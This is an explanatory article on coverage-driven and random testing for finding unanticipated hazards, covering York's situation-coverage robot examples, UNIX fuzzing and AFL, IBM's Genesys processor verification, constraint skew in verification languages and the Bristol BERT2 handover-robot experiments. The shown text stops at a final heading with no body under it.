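# Coverage-driven and random testing for unanticipated hazards in AI and autonomous systems

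## How a test can find a failure nobody specified

Software testing means running a program, or a machine that a program controls, and comparing what it does with what it ought to do. Engineers usually pick the inputs by hand, working from a list of requirements or from the source code. In random testing, a random generator supplies the inputs instead. In coverage-driven testing, engineers divide the space of possible inputs or situations into regions, record which regions the tests have reached, and aim further tests at the gaps. The two methods are often used together. People who build chips, robots, road vehicles and AI models use them to look for unanticipated hazards, meaning ways of causing harm that nobody had written into a requirement or planned a test for.

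### A robot meets snow

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, a University of York technical report, tell the story of a courier robot scanning for ice on a fast city road in cold weather. When a careless driver causes a pile-up ahead, the robot finds a path off the road that should let it skid to a halt just short of a large crowd of children. It adjusts its driving for grass, but the grass is covered in snow. The wheels do not grip as predicted, and the robot slides towards the children with its brakes locked.

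Suppose the software treats dry, wet and icy weather differently, and the developers test until every line and branch of the code has run at least once. Reaching 100% coverage would not reveal that snow was left out, because the code has no snow branch that could remain unexecuted. Tests drawn from the requirements would also miss the omission if nobody listed snow-covered ground as a surface the robot must handle, because they check the system only against its specification. Engineers call it a specification bug when the stated requirements fail to capture what people want.

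A third habit is to write and run scenarios, which describe a course of events such as a car cutting in. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this would have caught the problem either. A team can write only so many scenarios and tends to explore each one narrowly, but the trouble in the story begins once the robot has left its planned course and has to improvise. Testers and programmers also often share the same wrong assumptions, so the tests can miss exactly those parts of the program that have faults.

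The York proposal is to generate tests from a description of the robot's surroundings instead of its duties. An analyst lists the components of a situation (terrain, weather, other road users, missions), and a computer combines them. This indirect approach is useful because it can produce combinations the analyst never considered. Someone listing weather conditions for a northern city will probably include snow without thinking about grass verges or locked brakes, but the generator will eventually combine all three. If snow is missing from the list and the simulator can't produce it, though, no number of runs will include it.

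### Generator, constraints, checker and coverage model

A working test set-up has four parts besides the system under test, which may be a chip, a robot, a vehicle's software or an AI model.

The generator draws each test situation at random, including the road layout, the weather and, for example, the speed of a lorry arriving from the north. Constraints limit what it can draw, and engineers call this method constrained-random generation. Some constraints keep the tests valid. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor in which text can be both bold and small caps but not both subscript and superscript. Other constraints steer the tests towards conditions where the engineers expect trouble, for instance by making most runs wintry. Every constraint is also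 an assumption, and if one wrongly excludes some weather as impossible, the tests can miss a hazard that arises in that weather.

The checker, also called an oracle, decides whether a run shows a failure. Kuhn and colleagues consider this the most glaring difficulty in testing, since a thousand generated inputs are of little use to a tester who does not know what the system should do with them. The easiest of the three solutions they describe is to look only for crashes and other obvious breakdowns. A tester can also place assertions in the code, which are conditions that must hold at a given point, such as a divisor never being zero. In work on smart cards that Kuhn and colleagues cite, assertions combined with systematically generated inputs found 80% to 90% of errors. The hardest solution is to build a separate model of the system and use it to compute the right answer.

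The coverage model is the set of dimensions and values by which engineers sort their tests. In Alexander and colleagues' example for a simulated car, roads may leave a junction in any of four compass directions, which gives fifteen junction shapes, and the car may meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Combining each junction shape with each road user gives 60 coverage cells, and situation coverage is the share of those cells that the tests have reached. That share depends on what counts as reaching a cell. A tester could count the cell for a lorry at a T-junction because the map contains both. Alexander and colleagues favour measuring during the run, so that the cell counts only once the car has met the lorry at that junction and had to act to avoid breaking a traffic rule.

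The parts work in a loop. The generator draws a situation that the constraints allow, the system runs in it, the checker passes or fails the run, and the coverage model logs which cells the run touched. Engineers investigate the failures. They or a search program also adjust the constraints or probabilities so that the next batch is more likely to reach the empty cells. Coverage closure is the point at which every planned cell is either covered or deliberately excluded. Coverage only shows which cells remain untested, so it cannot find faults on its own.

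### New situations and new kinds of harm

A hazard can be unanticipated because nobody foresaw the harm or because nobody foresaw the route to it. In the snow story, the harm is familiar, since a heavy robot hits people, but nobody foresaw how it would happen. Alexander and colleagues think this is the usual case for autonomous robots. They give another example, in which a robot car that cannot tell people from lifelike statues skids and steers into one pedestrian to avoid hitting three mannequins. No analyst needs to imagine that sequence beforehand, because a checker with a broad rule against hitting people at speed will flag the run whatever caused it. Alexander and colleagues therefore take their pass-or-fail rules from high-level safety requirements rather than detailed ones about braking commands and detection times, which may themselves be wrong.

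A kind of harm that nobody foresaw is harder to catch, because the generator may produce it many times and the checker will pass it each time. In another of the York stories, a courier robot meets a garish ice-cream van with an object on its roof that looks roughly like a missile or a tank gun. The robot goes into panic evasion, crosses the opposing lane and crashes through a garden fence. It is badly damaged, but nobody is hurt, so a checker that looked only for injured people would pass this test. Random generation produces a wider range of situations, but recognising new kinds of harm in them takes a better rule or a person watching the recordings.

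### How many runs it takes

Suppose each run has the same probability p of exposing a particular failure, and the runs are independent. One run misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure that turns up once in 10,000 runs, 10,000 runs give a 63% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance takes about 30,000. As a rule of thumb the number needed for 95% is 3 divided by p, so a failure ten times rarer costs ten times as many runs. (Safety engineers also use the formula backwards, to estimate what may remain unfound after a long series of clean runs.)

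p depends on the generator as well as on the robot. Suppose snow appears in one generated run in a hundred, an emergency swerve onto the verge independently appears in one in a hundred, and the two together always cause a skid. Then p is 1 in 10,000. If the engineers add a constraint that makes every run snowy, p rises to 1 in 100 and about 300 runs are enough. If they add a constraint that excludes snow, p is zero, and so is the chance of finding the skid for any n.

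Testers could instead set the odds to match real life, but the generator might still miss situations common enough to matter. Alexander and colleagues argue that the estimated odds will always be somewhat off, so some situations will be more common on the road than in the generator. They suggest leaving a wide margin. If the safety target is one in a million, testers might want an estimate of one in a hundred million before ignoring a situation.

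### Counting combinations

The number of possible test scenarios grows quickly with the number of dimensions used to describe them. Ten dimensions (weather, surface, lighting, type of road user and so on) with five values each give 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Few simulators are fast enough to run them all, and a detailed description of a street would need more than ten dimensions.

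The count is far smaller for combinations of only a few dimensions. There are 45 ways to choose two dimensions out of ten, and each choice has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three dimensions, each with 125 triples of values, which makes 15,000 triples. Each test sets a value for all ten dimensions, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. According to tables in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010), 36 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair, and 185 are enough to cover every triple.

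| Dimensions combined | Number of combinations | Random runs for a 95% chance of hitting one given combination | Designed tests known to hit all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 74 | 36 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 373 | 185 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 1,871 | 1,245 |
| 10 (all) | 9,765,625 | about 29 million | 9,765,625 |

The third column comes from the detection formula, assuming every value is equally likely, and the last comes from Colbourn and colleagues. If a failure depends on only four of the ten dimensions, fewer than two thousand random runs will probably expose it, even though there are millions of complete combinations. The number of runs needed therefore depends heavily on how many factors must combine to cause a real failure.

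Kuhn and colleagues gathered evidence on how many values must combine to trigger a failure, using medical devices, a web browser, a server and a NASA database system. In the NASA system, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, while combinations of up to two values accounted for 93% and of up to three for 98%. In the other systems, the cumulative share reached 100% at between four and six values. They also warn that tests covering only pairs of values may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page on applying these methods to self-driving cars, gives an example of a four-factor failure, a fatal crash that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height, and its angle to the car.

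The pattern is useful but has limits. It comes from conventional programs, where a failure often depends on a few "if" conditions, and a neural network has no such conditions to count. The tallies also include only failures that somebody found, and failures that need many factors are the hardest to find. Finally, testers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed or brightness into a few bands, and they may put the boundaries in the wrong places.

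In practice, testers often guarantee coverage of all pairs or triples of parameter values and choose the rest at random. Figures from Kuhn and colleagues help show why both are useful. For ten parameters with four values each, their tool covered all triples in 151 tests. The same number of random tests covered about 90% of them, and covering every triple at random took 914. Random testing alone is therefore an inefficient way to cover every triple. But a very compact designed set contains few of the larger combinations because it has so few tests. In one of their examples, a set built to cover all pairs happened to include 43% of the four-way combinations, while an equal number of random tests included 50%. Randomising whatever the plan leaves open takes almost no extra effort and covers some of these larger combinations.

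### Fuzzing

The simplest version of random testing uses no coverage model and almost no constraints. Barton Miller set it as a project for a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them had been working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line kept inserting stray characters into the commands, as expected, but the researchers were surprised that these characters made ordinary programs crash.

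A program called fuzz produced streams of random characters, which its developers fed to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX. Most programs received streams of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters. The developers checked only whether a program crashed or hung, so a program that produced wrong output still passed. On the six systems they tested at length, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed. One of the six was a commercial release that had been through its maker's product testing, and it was as susceptible as the others.

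Random input triggered one bug that a planned test would probably have missed. The characters `!o%8f` crashed a version of the C shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands. In that shell, an exclamation mark repeats the last command that begins with the characters after it. No earlier command matched, so the shell put the typed text into an error message and passed the message to a printing routine. That routine treats a percent sign as a slot for a value, and `%8f` calls for a number. The shell had not supplied one, and it crashed. Command repetition and formatted printing are each sensible features, but the fault lay in their interaction, and a tester working through the manual feature by feature would have had little reason to type those characters. Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs remained.

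Plain fuzzing has trouble with programs that expect structured input, because nearly every random string is nonsense and the program rejects it early. Later fuzzers addressed this by using coverage to guide the search. The best-known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and which the AFL++ project carries on. AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes the loop. The user supplies a few starting files. The fuzzer takes one from the queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and makes many altered copies by flipping bits, changing numbers and the like. It then runs the program on each copy. If a copy makes the program jump between two points in its code in a way no earlier input did, the fuzzer adds that copy to the queue and later alters it in the same way, so it can build on small advances even though it makes each change with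 almost no knowledge of the program.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, an old description of the original tool, AFL, compares fuzzing methods on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct jumps in the code, and its best input contained only the first four bytes of a valid edit list. Over a comparable number of cycles, the full AFL method reached 2,597 jumps and built an edit list with four sections, without being given the format. This is a large gain in coverage, but the gain in faults found is less clear. In a second experiment, which started from a valid file and used only simple mutations, the full method produced one crash and blind fuzzing produced none.

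Here the cells of the coverage model come from the program's own code, so nobody has to list them and the method takes little effort to apply. But the courier robot's problem returns. If the code has no branch for snow, a snowy input may not cause any new jump, and the fuzzer discards it unless it causes an outright failure. The problem is worse for neural networks, as NIST points out, because their behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data and very little on branches in code. For such systems, NIST recommends measuring how much of the input space the tests have covered.

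### The uniformity assumption

Any coverage model assumes that all tests in the same cell would give the same result, pass or fail. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. Without it, the result of one test gives no information about the others in its cell.

It is rarely quite true. In their 60-cell example, a hypothetical car's software ignores the length and turning circle of other vehicles. A lorry comes to a crossroads from the north and the car from the east, and the car times its turn to coincide with the lorry's. The lorry takes longer to clear the crossroads than the software allows for, its back wheels swing wide, and the two may collide. The cell "lorry at a crossroads" contains this case along with every harmless meeting with a lorry at a crossroads, because the model does not specify directions of approach, speeds or timing. A tester could therefore cover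 all 60 cells without finding the fault.

Finer cells would help, but they would bring the multiplication described above. A less demanding option is to require several hits in each cell, say ten, from runs that vary randomly in everything the model leaves out. This also guards against a known problem with automatic generators, which tend to do the minimum needed to meet a coverage target, producing tests that each satisfy one requirement and barely challenge the system.

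The choice of cells also needs a justification. It might rest on what has caused trouble for similar machines before, on an abstract model of how a robot senses and acts, or on a systematic breakdown of the environment from general to particular. Testers can then check the choice by planting defects, called seeded faults, and counting how many the tests expose. Researchers at York later did this with a simulated car. Alexander and colleagues expect such trials to be better at showing where a coverage model falls short than at proving it adequate. The failure rates that safety-critical systems must meet are too low for any practical number of experiments to confirm.

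## Processor chips: where random generation and coverage were joined

Engineers write a processor's design as code and run it in a simulator before a factory makes the chip. Checking the design against its specification is called functional verification. Mistakes that reach the manufactured chip are expensive. In *Test Program Generation for Functional Verification of PowePC Processors in IBM* (1995), Aharon, Goodman and colleagues put the cost of making one trial version of a processor at $150,000 to $1 million, not including debugging. IBM therefore had good reason to look for bugs nobody had predicted, and by 1990 its engineers were using random generation and coverage together to find them.

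### From hand-written tests to Genesys

At first, designers and test engineers wrote most of their tests by hand. *Dynamic process for the generation of biased pseudo-random test patterns*, a 1990 IBM patent by Aharon, Bar-David and colleagues, explains why this worked badly. Designers knew one part of the chip well but often knew little about the environment in which the tests ran. Test engineers were better at writing tests but could overlook situations the design had to handle. Running every possible test would have taken far too long, and methods for proving a design correct did not scale to a whole processor.

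Some earlier programs generated tests automatically, but they assembled each test in full before running any of it. They had no record of what each register (a small store for one number inside the processor) would hold partway through, so they had to avoid many sequences of instructions. For example, they generated only forward jumps, because a backward jump might repeat forever. IBM's first biased random generator, from the mid-1980s, picks an instruction, executes it on a software model of the processor and records the result before picking the next. It can therefore produce sequences that the older programs had to avoid.

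The generator is "biased" because engineers set the odds. They favoured memory addresses near the edge of a page (one of the sections a computer divides its memory into) and additions with long chains of carried digits. The first set of biases usually missed some situations in the specification, so engineers used coverage analysis to find these "holes" and added biases to reach them. They also seeded faults by leaving one block out of the software model, then estimated how likely the generated tests were to reveal the omission. If the chance was too low, they changed the biases again.

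Each of these early generators served one processor architecture, the set of instructions and rules shared by a family of chips, and a new architecture required a new tool costing millions of dollars. Genesys, which IBM developed in 1991, separated the general test generator from a description of the architecture and a database of testing knowledge. Test engineers could add what they had learned to the database themselves, without waiting for the tool's developers. By the end of the first PowerPC project, the database held about 1,000 small functions, which later projects reused. Adapting the tool from one PowerPC design to a smaller related one took two person-months.

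Genesys-Pro, which IBM began in 1998, kept this division. It added a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying many rules at once, and a programming language for describing tests.

### One add instruction

Suppose an engineer wants tests in which every add instruction has at least one operand above 9,999. The request leaves almost everything else open, including the other operand, the registers and the instructions before and after.

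Genesys-Pro combines the request with two sets of rules. Validity rules come from the architecture. For example, a memory address must equal the number in a base register plus an offset. Expert rules come from people who know where bugs tend to be. For example, 30% of additions should come to exactly zero. The solver must satisfy the validity rules and, in this example, the request, but it may drop an expert rule that conflicts with them.

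On a 32-bit machine, each operand can start as any whole number from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The request limits one operand to 10,000 and above. If the zero rule applies to this addition, the other operand must be the negative of the first, so the solver limits it to −10,000 and below. No other rule narrows the ranges, so the solver picks a value at random, say 48,213, which leaves only −48,213 for the other operand. It then draws the registers, perhaps 7 and 12 for the operands and 3 for the result. If an earlier instruction has left 5 in register 12, the solver has to use a different register. Removing impossible values before each random choice avoids many choices that would leave no valid value for a later one.

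Without the zero rule, two random 32-bit operands add up to zero about once in 4.3 billion tries. By the detection formula, a 95% chance of seeing a zero sum takes about 13 billion additions without the rule and nine with it.

The reference model, a separate program that follows the architecture exactly, then executes the instruction. It puts zero in register 3 and sets a flag recording that the result was zero. The finished test contains the starting values, the instructions and these expected results. Engineers run the test on the simulated chip design and compare its results with the expected ones. If the design leaves the flag unset, the mismatch exposes the bug, even if nobody thought to test for a missing flag.

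A coverage model for this example might sort additions into six cells, by result (negative, zero or positive) and by whether the next instruction is a branch that depends on the flag. After a night of tests, the report could show a hole, with many zero results and many such branches but no zero result followed directly by such a branch. An engineer can fill the hole by raising the odds of a branch after any instruction that changes the flag, which is one of the biases in the 1990 patent.

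### Bugs, tests and effort

About a hundred designers and test engineers at four IBM sites had used Genesys daily for two years when Aharon and colleagues reported on six PowerPC designs. Verification was complete for three of the designs and had found 450, 480 and 600 bugs in them. The first silicon of all three was fully functional.

They also compared the third of these chips with an earlier IBM processor, which engineers had verified with an older generator. The earlier chip took five times as many simulation cycles, and its simulation period lasted fifteen months rather than six. Genesys produced only about 10 instructions a second, compared with 50 for the older generator, so any gain came from better tests. Because the older method was also largely random, with only some testing knowledge built in, the comparison suggests that steering helps random testing a lot. It was not a controlled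 experiment, though, because the chips differed.

*Industrial Experience with Test Generation Languages for Processor Verification* (Behm, Ludden and colleagues, 2004) compares Genesys on the POWER4 processor with Genesys-Pro on its successor, POWER5. A template here is a partly specified test from which a generator makes many complete tests.

| | POWER4 with Genesys | POWER5 with Genesys-Pro |
|---|---|---|
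| Test templates | 35,000 | 2,000 |
| Simulation time on the same computers | 90 days | 4 days |
| Engineers writing templates | about 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Queue of undecided branches | Boundary cases missed; bugs reached hardware | Full coverage; 3 bugs found before silicon, none reached hardware |
| Instruction cache holding duplicate lines | General test impossible to write; bugs reached hardware | Full coverage; no bugs reached hardware |

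Scripts had produced about 33,000 of the old templates by listing simple combinations, such as all pairs of instructions. Engineers wrote the new ones by hand to target particular mechanisms inside the chip, and left unimportant details random. But an experienced engineer needed two to six months to learn the full language.

The bug results are encouraging, but the POWER5 team presumably also knew what had gone wrong on POWER4, and developers of the tools co-wrote both IBM studies. Behm and colleagues say that the two full sets of templates achieved the same coverage, yet the older set missed bugs in the branch queue. This is probably because the overall coverage model did not count that queue's boundary cases. If so, two test sets with equal coverage scores could miss different bugs.

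### Reading a coverage report

Real coverage reports have far more than six cells, and a long list of empty cells is hard to interpret. In 2002, IBM researchers published a method called hole analysis, which groups empty cells by what they have in common. In *Debugging Functional Coverage Models*, Amer and Hany work through an example from a data bus, which carries data between parts of a chip. The coverage model combines eight burst types (patterns for sending several items in a row), reading or writing, and locked or unlocked access, which makes 32 cells. Tests had reached every individual value but only 24 of the 32 cells.

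The first step is to ignore one dimension, here burst type, and look at the totals for the other two. Every read combination is at 100% and every write combination is at 50%, so all the gaps are in writes. The program then merges neighbouring gaps, reducing the eight empty cells to one line that covers writes in four of the burst types, locked or unlocked. An engineer can act on that line much faster than on eight separate entries.

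The same researchers found that tests of a real arithmetic unit had exercised every value of all 138 individual dimensions but only 30.78% of the model's 45,991 cells, so a team checking one dimension at a time would have thought its testing was complete.

A coverage hole can have several causes. The generator may reach that cell too rarely, or a constraint may forbid it. The architecture may rule out the combination, in which case engineers can exclude the cell, but wrongly excluding a cell as impossible hides the gap. The coverage model may also be wrong, since these models can contain bugs too, as Amer and Hany note.

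### e, Specman and SystemVerilog

IBM built its generators for its own processors. In 1992, the Israeli engineer Yoav Hollander, who later proposed applying related ideas to AI models, developed a more general language called e for a program named Specman. In 1995 he founded a company, later called Verisity, to sell Specman, which reached the market in 1996.

In e, every field of a test is random unless the engineer restricts it. For a data packet, an engineer might write a soft constraint that the length should be between 64 and 1,500 bytes, which a particular test can override. A hard constraint would exclude lengths that must never occur. The engineer can define the coverage model in the same language by listing which values to record, at what event, and which of them to combine. Engineers can also write assertions about timing, such as that an acknowledgement must follow each request.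 A team could write the generator's rules, the coverage model and part of the checker as code and reuse them on another chip.

Specman soon had a rival, Vera. Sun Microsystems created Vera for its own use and later released it commercially, according to Siemens' *The Walking LRM*, a memoir by the language developer Dave Rich. The two languages were incompatible, so companies had trouble sharing test models. Bergeron (2002), in *Language Attributes Ensure IC Verification*, estimated that about 10% of chip designers using the two main design languages had adopted a verification language, mostly Specman or Vera, and that use was growing by more than 50% a year.

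SystemVerilog, which first appeared in 2002, ended most of this division. As Flake, Moorby and Golson recount in *Verilog HDL and its ancestors and descendants*, it combined the design language Verilog with Vera and much of a newer language, Superlog, and became an international standard in 2005. Its verification features therefore came directly from Vera, though Teplitsky, Metodi and Azaria, in *Coverage Driven Distribution of Constrained Random Stimuli*, trace constraint languages for hardware back to e. (They work for Cadence, which now owns Specman.) By 2004, according to Edwards in *Design and Verification Languages*, engineers commonly used one language to generate biased random tests, measure what the tests had exercised and check rules during the run.

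### How a harmless constraint hides a corner

Constraints also change the odds in ways their writers may not notice. Ballance's *Tackling Random Blind Spots with Strategy-Driven Stimulus Generation* gives an example with two variables, A and B, each a whole number from 0 to 15. Without constraints, there are 256 equally likely pairs. If a constraint then requires B to be 0 whenever A is greater than 1, each variable can still take all 16 values.

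But only 46 pairs are still legal. When A is 0 or 1, B can take any of its 16 values, which gives 32 pairs. The other 14 values of A have one pair each. The SystemVerilog standard requires the generator to choose each legal combination with equal probability, so A is now 0 or 1 in 70% of tests. A is 15 in one test out of 46 on average, instead of one in 16, and the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of producing that value rises from 47 to 137.

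The effect can be extreme with larger numbers. Teplitsky and colleagues describe packets of data written to memory. Each packet has a 32-bit start address and an end address no lower than the start, and its size is the difference between the two. The engineers suspect bugs at the two ends of memory, so they want small, medium and large packets there. Most pairs of addresses allowed by these rules lie far apart, so when the SystemVerilog generator produced 1,000 packets, every one was large and none touched either end of memory. A small packet, under 1,024 bytes, should appear about once in two million tries. The engineers also wanted small packets starting at address zero, and each try has about a one in nine quadrillion chance of producing one.

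When the Cadence team assigned a weight to each address range and packet size by hand, the generators in both languages reached every cell. This takes considerable skill, because weights on one variable can disturb another and even the order of the instructions matters. In 2003, IBM researchers tried to automate the feedback with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that can learn which generator settings lead to which cells. Teplitsky and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the generator read the coverage goals in advance and derived the weights itself. It filled the packet example evenly. On a standard protocol for connecting parts of a chip, with 1,651 cells, it reached 97.5% coverage in 1,000 transactions, compared with 79.5% for the ordinary e generator and 69% for the SystemVerilog generator.

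These figures count cells, and the experiment did not measure how many bugs each method found. The paper describes coverage closure as only a measurable stand-in for the real goal, removing bugs. Steering every test towards the listed cells could do harm if the list is poor. Ballance uses the term "imagination gap" for the difficulty people have in thinking of obscure combinations that need testing, and sees unsteered random runs as the way to close it. A typical project therefore has a long random phase between its first hand-directed tests and the final push for coverage.

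The skew is hardest to see in that middle phase, since corner cases that nobody listed never appear in a coverage report. Ballance addresses this by having the tool derive extra targets automatically. It can split each variable into, say, 64 ranges, add the variable's smallest and largest values, and pick out values mentioned in the constraints. If a rule applies only when A is between 1 and 5, the tool makes sure that some tests use those values. Engineers don't have to guess where the bugs are, but the tool can only divide up variables they have already described.

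### Why the method suits chips

A processor's written architecture lists the instructions, the registers and what each instruction should do. Every instruction has a fixed format with a limited number of bits. A generator with the full list can produce any legal instruction, so it is unlikely to omit something as basic as the snow in the courier robot's story.

The architecture also makes it possible to check results exactly. IBM already needed a PowerPC simulator, about 40,000 lines of code, so that programmers could develop operating systems before the chip existed, and the test generator used it to compute the correct results. Someone testing a robot that hands objects to people has no comparable program to predict the correct movement in every situation.

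Test runs are also cheap compared with making a chip, and nobody gets hurt. Engineers can spread them over hundreds of computers. Even so, verifying one IBM processor before Genesys took fifteen billion simulated cycles and occupied hundreds of computers for a year. Engineers can also repeat a failure by saving the random seed, the starting number from which the generator derives all its choices. Ballance points out that a seed is less useful after a change to the design or the test set-up, because it may then produce a different test.

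These advantages also apply to newer chips. Any company can implement RISC-V, an open architecture, so many more companies now have to verify their own processors. *Rolling the dice with random instructions is the safe bet*, by Davidmann, Moore and colleagues, describes verifying RISC-V processors with an open-source random instruction generator.

### What still escapes

Some bugs escape because the tests never reach them, as happened in POWER4's branch queue. Others may appear only after test sequences that are too long to simulate in a reasonable time. For POWER7, IBM's engineers also put a random generator on the finished chip, which runs far faster than a simulation of it. The reference model was no longer available to supply the correct answers, so they had to check the results in other ways.

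The checker can miss errors that the chip and the reference model share. If the architecture document specifies the wrong behaviour, both will follow it and the test will pass. Functional verification does not cover such specification bugs. The test will also pass if the chip's designers and the model's writers misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. IBM gained some protection by having separate teams maintain the reference model and the architecture description inside the generator, since a mistake by one team could show up as a mismatch with the other team's work.

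A checker can also miss harm that does not affect what it compares. The PowerPC tests compared the final state of the simulated design with that of the reference model. A chip could compute every result correctly but take slightly longer when a secret key contains certain digits, which could let an attacker work out the key by timing the chip. A checker that compares only final values would pass that chip, just as one that checks only for injuries would pass the courier robot's crash through the fence.

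## A robot handing an object to a person

A robot's software resembles a chip in that many modules run at once and exchange signals. This similarity led a group in Bristol to try the chip method on a robot that works beside people. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) describe the first version in *Coverage-Driven Verification* and thank Yoav Hollander, the creator of e, for discussions. Over the following year, the group added more safety rules, a longer task and a second robot.

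### The handover

The robot, BERT2, is a humanoid torso with two arms. In the full task, it hands a person the legs of a table they are assembling together. A handover begins when the person gives a voice command. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and signals that it is ready, and the person gives a second command to show that they are ready too. The software then checks three sensor readings: whether the person's head is turned towards the object (gaze), whether someone is pulling on it (pressure) and whether a hand is near it (location). The robot should let go if all three readings are positive and keep hold otherwise. It abandons the handover if a command or a reading takes too long, and the person may also lose interest and turn away.

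The control program has about 200 statements and is the same in the simulator as on the real robot. The simulator also models physics, sensors and a person, represented by a floating head and hand.

### One test from start to finish

A test of this robot has to coordinate speech, movement and timing. Choosing all of these at once would mean solving a very large constraint problem, so the Bristol generator works in two steps. It first produces an abstract sequence of actions with no numbers: give the start command, wait, listen for the robot's signal, say "ready", wait, look at the object, pull on it, put a hand on it.

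The second step fills in the values. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the start command lasts five seconds, and the person waits two seconds and then allows the robot up to 60 seconds to announce the handover. For "look at the object", the generator draws the head's offset, distance and angle from ranges that count as looking, so one abstract sequence can yield any number of concrete tests.

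A component called the driver passes each action to the right part of the simulator. For example, it turns the simulated head, the simulated gaze sensor registers the movement, and the robot's program then receives a reading. Feeding values straight into the program would be simpler, but this can easily create situations that would never occur in practice, as Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) point out in *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*.

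Several checkers monitor each run. One passes the run if the robot releases the object within three seconds of all three readings turning positive. Another checks the position of the person's hand in the simulator whenever the program orders the gripper to close, and records a failure if the centres of the gripper and the hand are within five centimetres of each other.

The coverage collector logs which lines of the program ran, which checkers started, and which combination of human behaviour and robot response occurred. The example test falls in the cell "all readings positive, object released". The model has 33 such cells, but a correct program should never produce 13 of them, which leaves 20 to reach. (Situation coverage, as the York group defines it, counts only what happens around the robot.)

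### Three ways to choose the actions

The Bristol group compared three methods for the abstract step. Unconstrained generation strings together random actions, so the simulated person may say "ready" before anyone has activated the robot. Constrained generation also strings together random actions, but starts every test by activating the robot.

Model-based generation starts from a formal model of the interaction, which the researchers built by hand. The model consists of linked diagrams of states and timed transitions for the robot, the person's behaviour and the sensors. A model checker, a program that explores every path through the model, can then look for one on which all three readings are positive and the robot lets go. The generator deletes the robot's steps from that path, since the real program will supply them, and keeps the person's steps as the abstract test.

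The table gives the results from Araiza-Illan and colleagues, who used separate sets of tests for the checkers and for the combined situations.

| | Unconstrained | Constrained | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run with the checkers | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Checkers triggered, out of 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Code for releasing the object | Never ran | Never ran | Ran |
| Person's hand too close to the closing gripper | 2 tests | None | None |
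| Robot hand faster than 250 mm per second | Every test | Every test | Every test |
| Robot hit the person above that speed | None | None | 1 test |
| Tests run for combined situations | 100 | Not tried | 340 |
| Combined situations reached, out of 20 | 7 | Not tried | 18 |

Four model-based tests thus triggered more checkers than 200 random ones. The log of combined situations shows that in 55 of the 100 random tests, the person never activated the robot, and in another 11 the person gave the first command but not the second. The other 34 reached the sensor readings, but all three readings were negative in 26 of them and only one was positive in the remaining eight.

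Random tests rarely produce the sequence of actions a handover needs. Suppose a handover needs five particular actions in a fixed order, and each test draws five actions at random from a list of ten, with repeats allowed. On average, one test in 100,000 will get the sequence right, and it would take about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real tests can be longer and can include harmless extra actions, which makes success more likely. Even so, in two later experiments with table legs, only 1 of 100 random tests in one and 3 of 160 in the other led to a correct release.

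In the model, the person always follows the procedure, so the model-based tests missed two cells, one in which the person never starts the robot and one in which the person starts it but never says "ready". Random tests had already covered both, so the researchers did not need to target them.

### A simulated person with goals

Building the formal model took time and some skill in logic, so the group tried another kind of model, the belief-desire-intention agent. This is a program that holds beliefs and goals and picks plans that suit them, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning. A controlling program gives the simulated person a set of beliefs, for instance that it should ask for three legs and get bored at the end. The generator then records the resulting actions as an abstract test.

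With 38 possible beliefs, there are about 275 billion sets to choose from. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared choosing the sets by hand, choosing them at random, and learning which to choose. The learning program earned points when a set made the agents use more of their plans and lost points when coverage was poor. It settled on its choices after about three hours. All three methods reached the highest code coverage possible. Learning saved the engineers work, but the sets they picked using their own knowledge of the task produced more complete handovers. Tests got far enough to check the release rule in 91 of 138 runs with hand-picked beliefs, 24 of 134 with learned ones and 7 of 100 with random ones.

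*Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) contains the fullest comparison, with 160 tests of the table task for each method.

| | Random actions | Model checker | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined situations reached, out of 14 groups | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Tests that checked the release rule | 3 | 45 | 36 |
| Tests in which the robot decided too late | 4 | 50 | 16 |
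| Tests with a hand too close to the closing gripper | 31 | 2 | 4 |

The agent tests together ran 92% of the program's lines, the highest of the three. Araiza-Illan and colleagues call them the most effective at finding violations because they also found two failures of a rule about people who are not ready, which no other test broke. However, in the last row, random tests exposed the danger to the person's hand far more often than tests from either kind of model, presumably because a simulated person who follows the procedure keeps clear until the robot offers the leg. These figures are counts of failing runs, though, and all 31 may come from one fault.

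### Checking without a reference model

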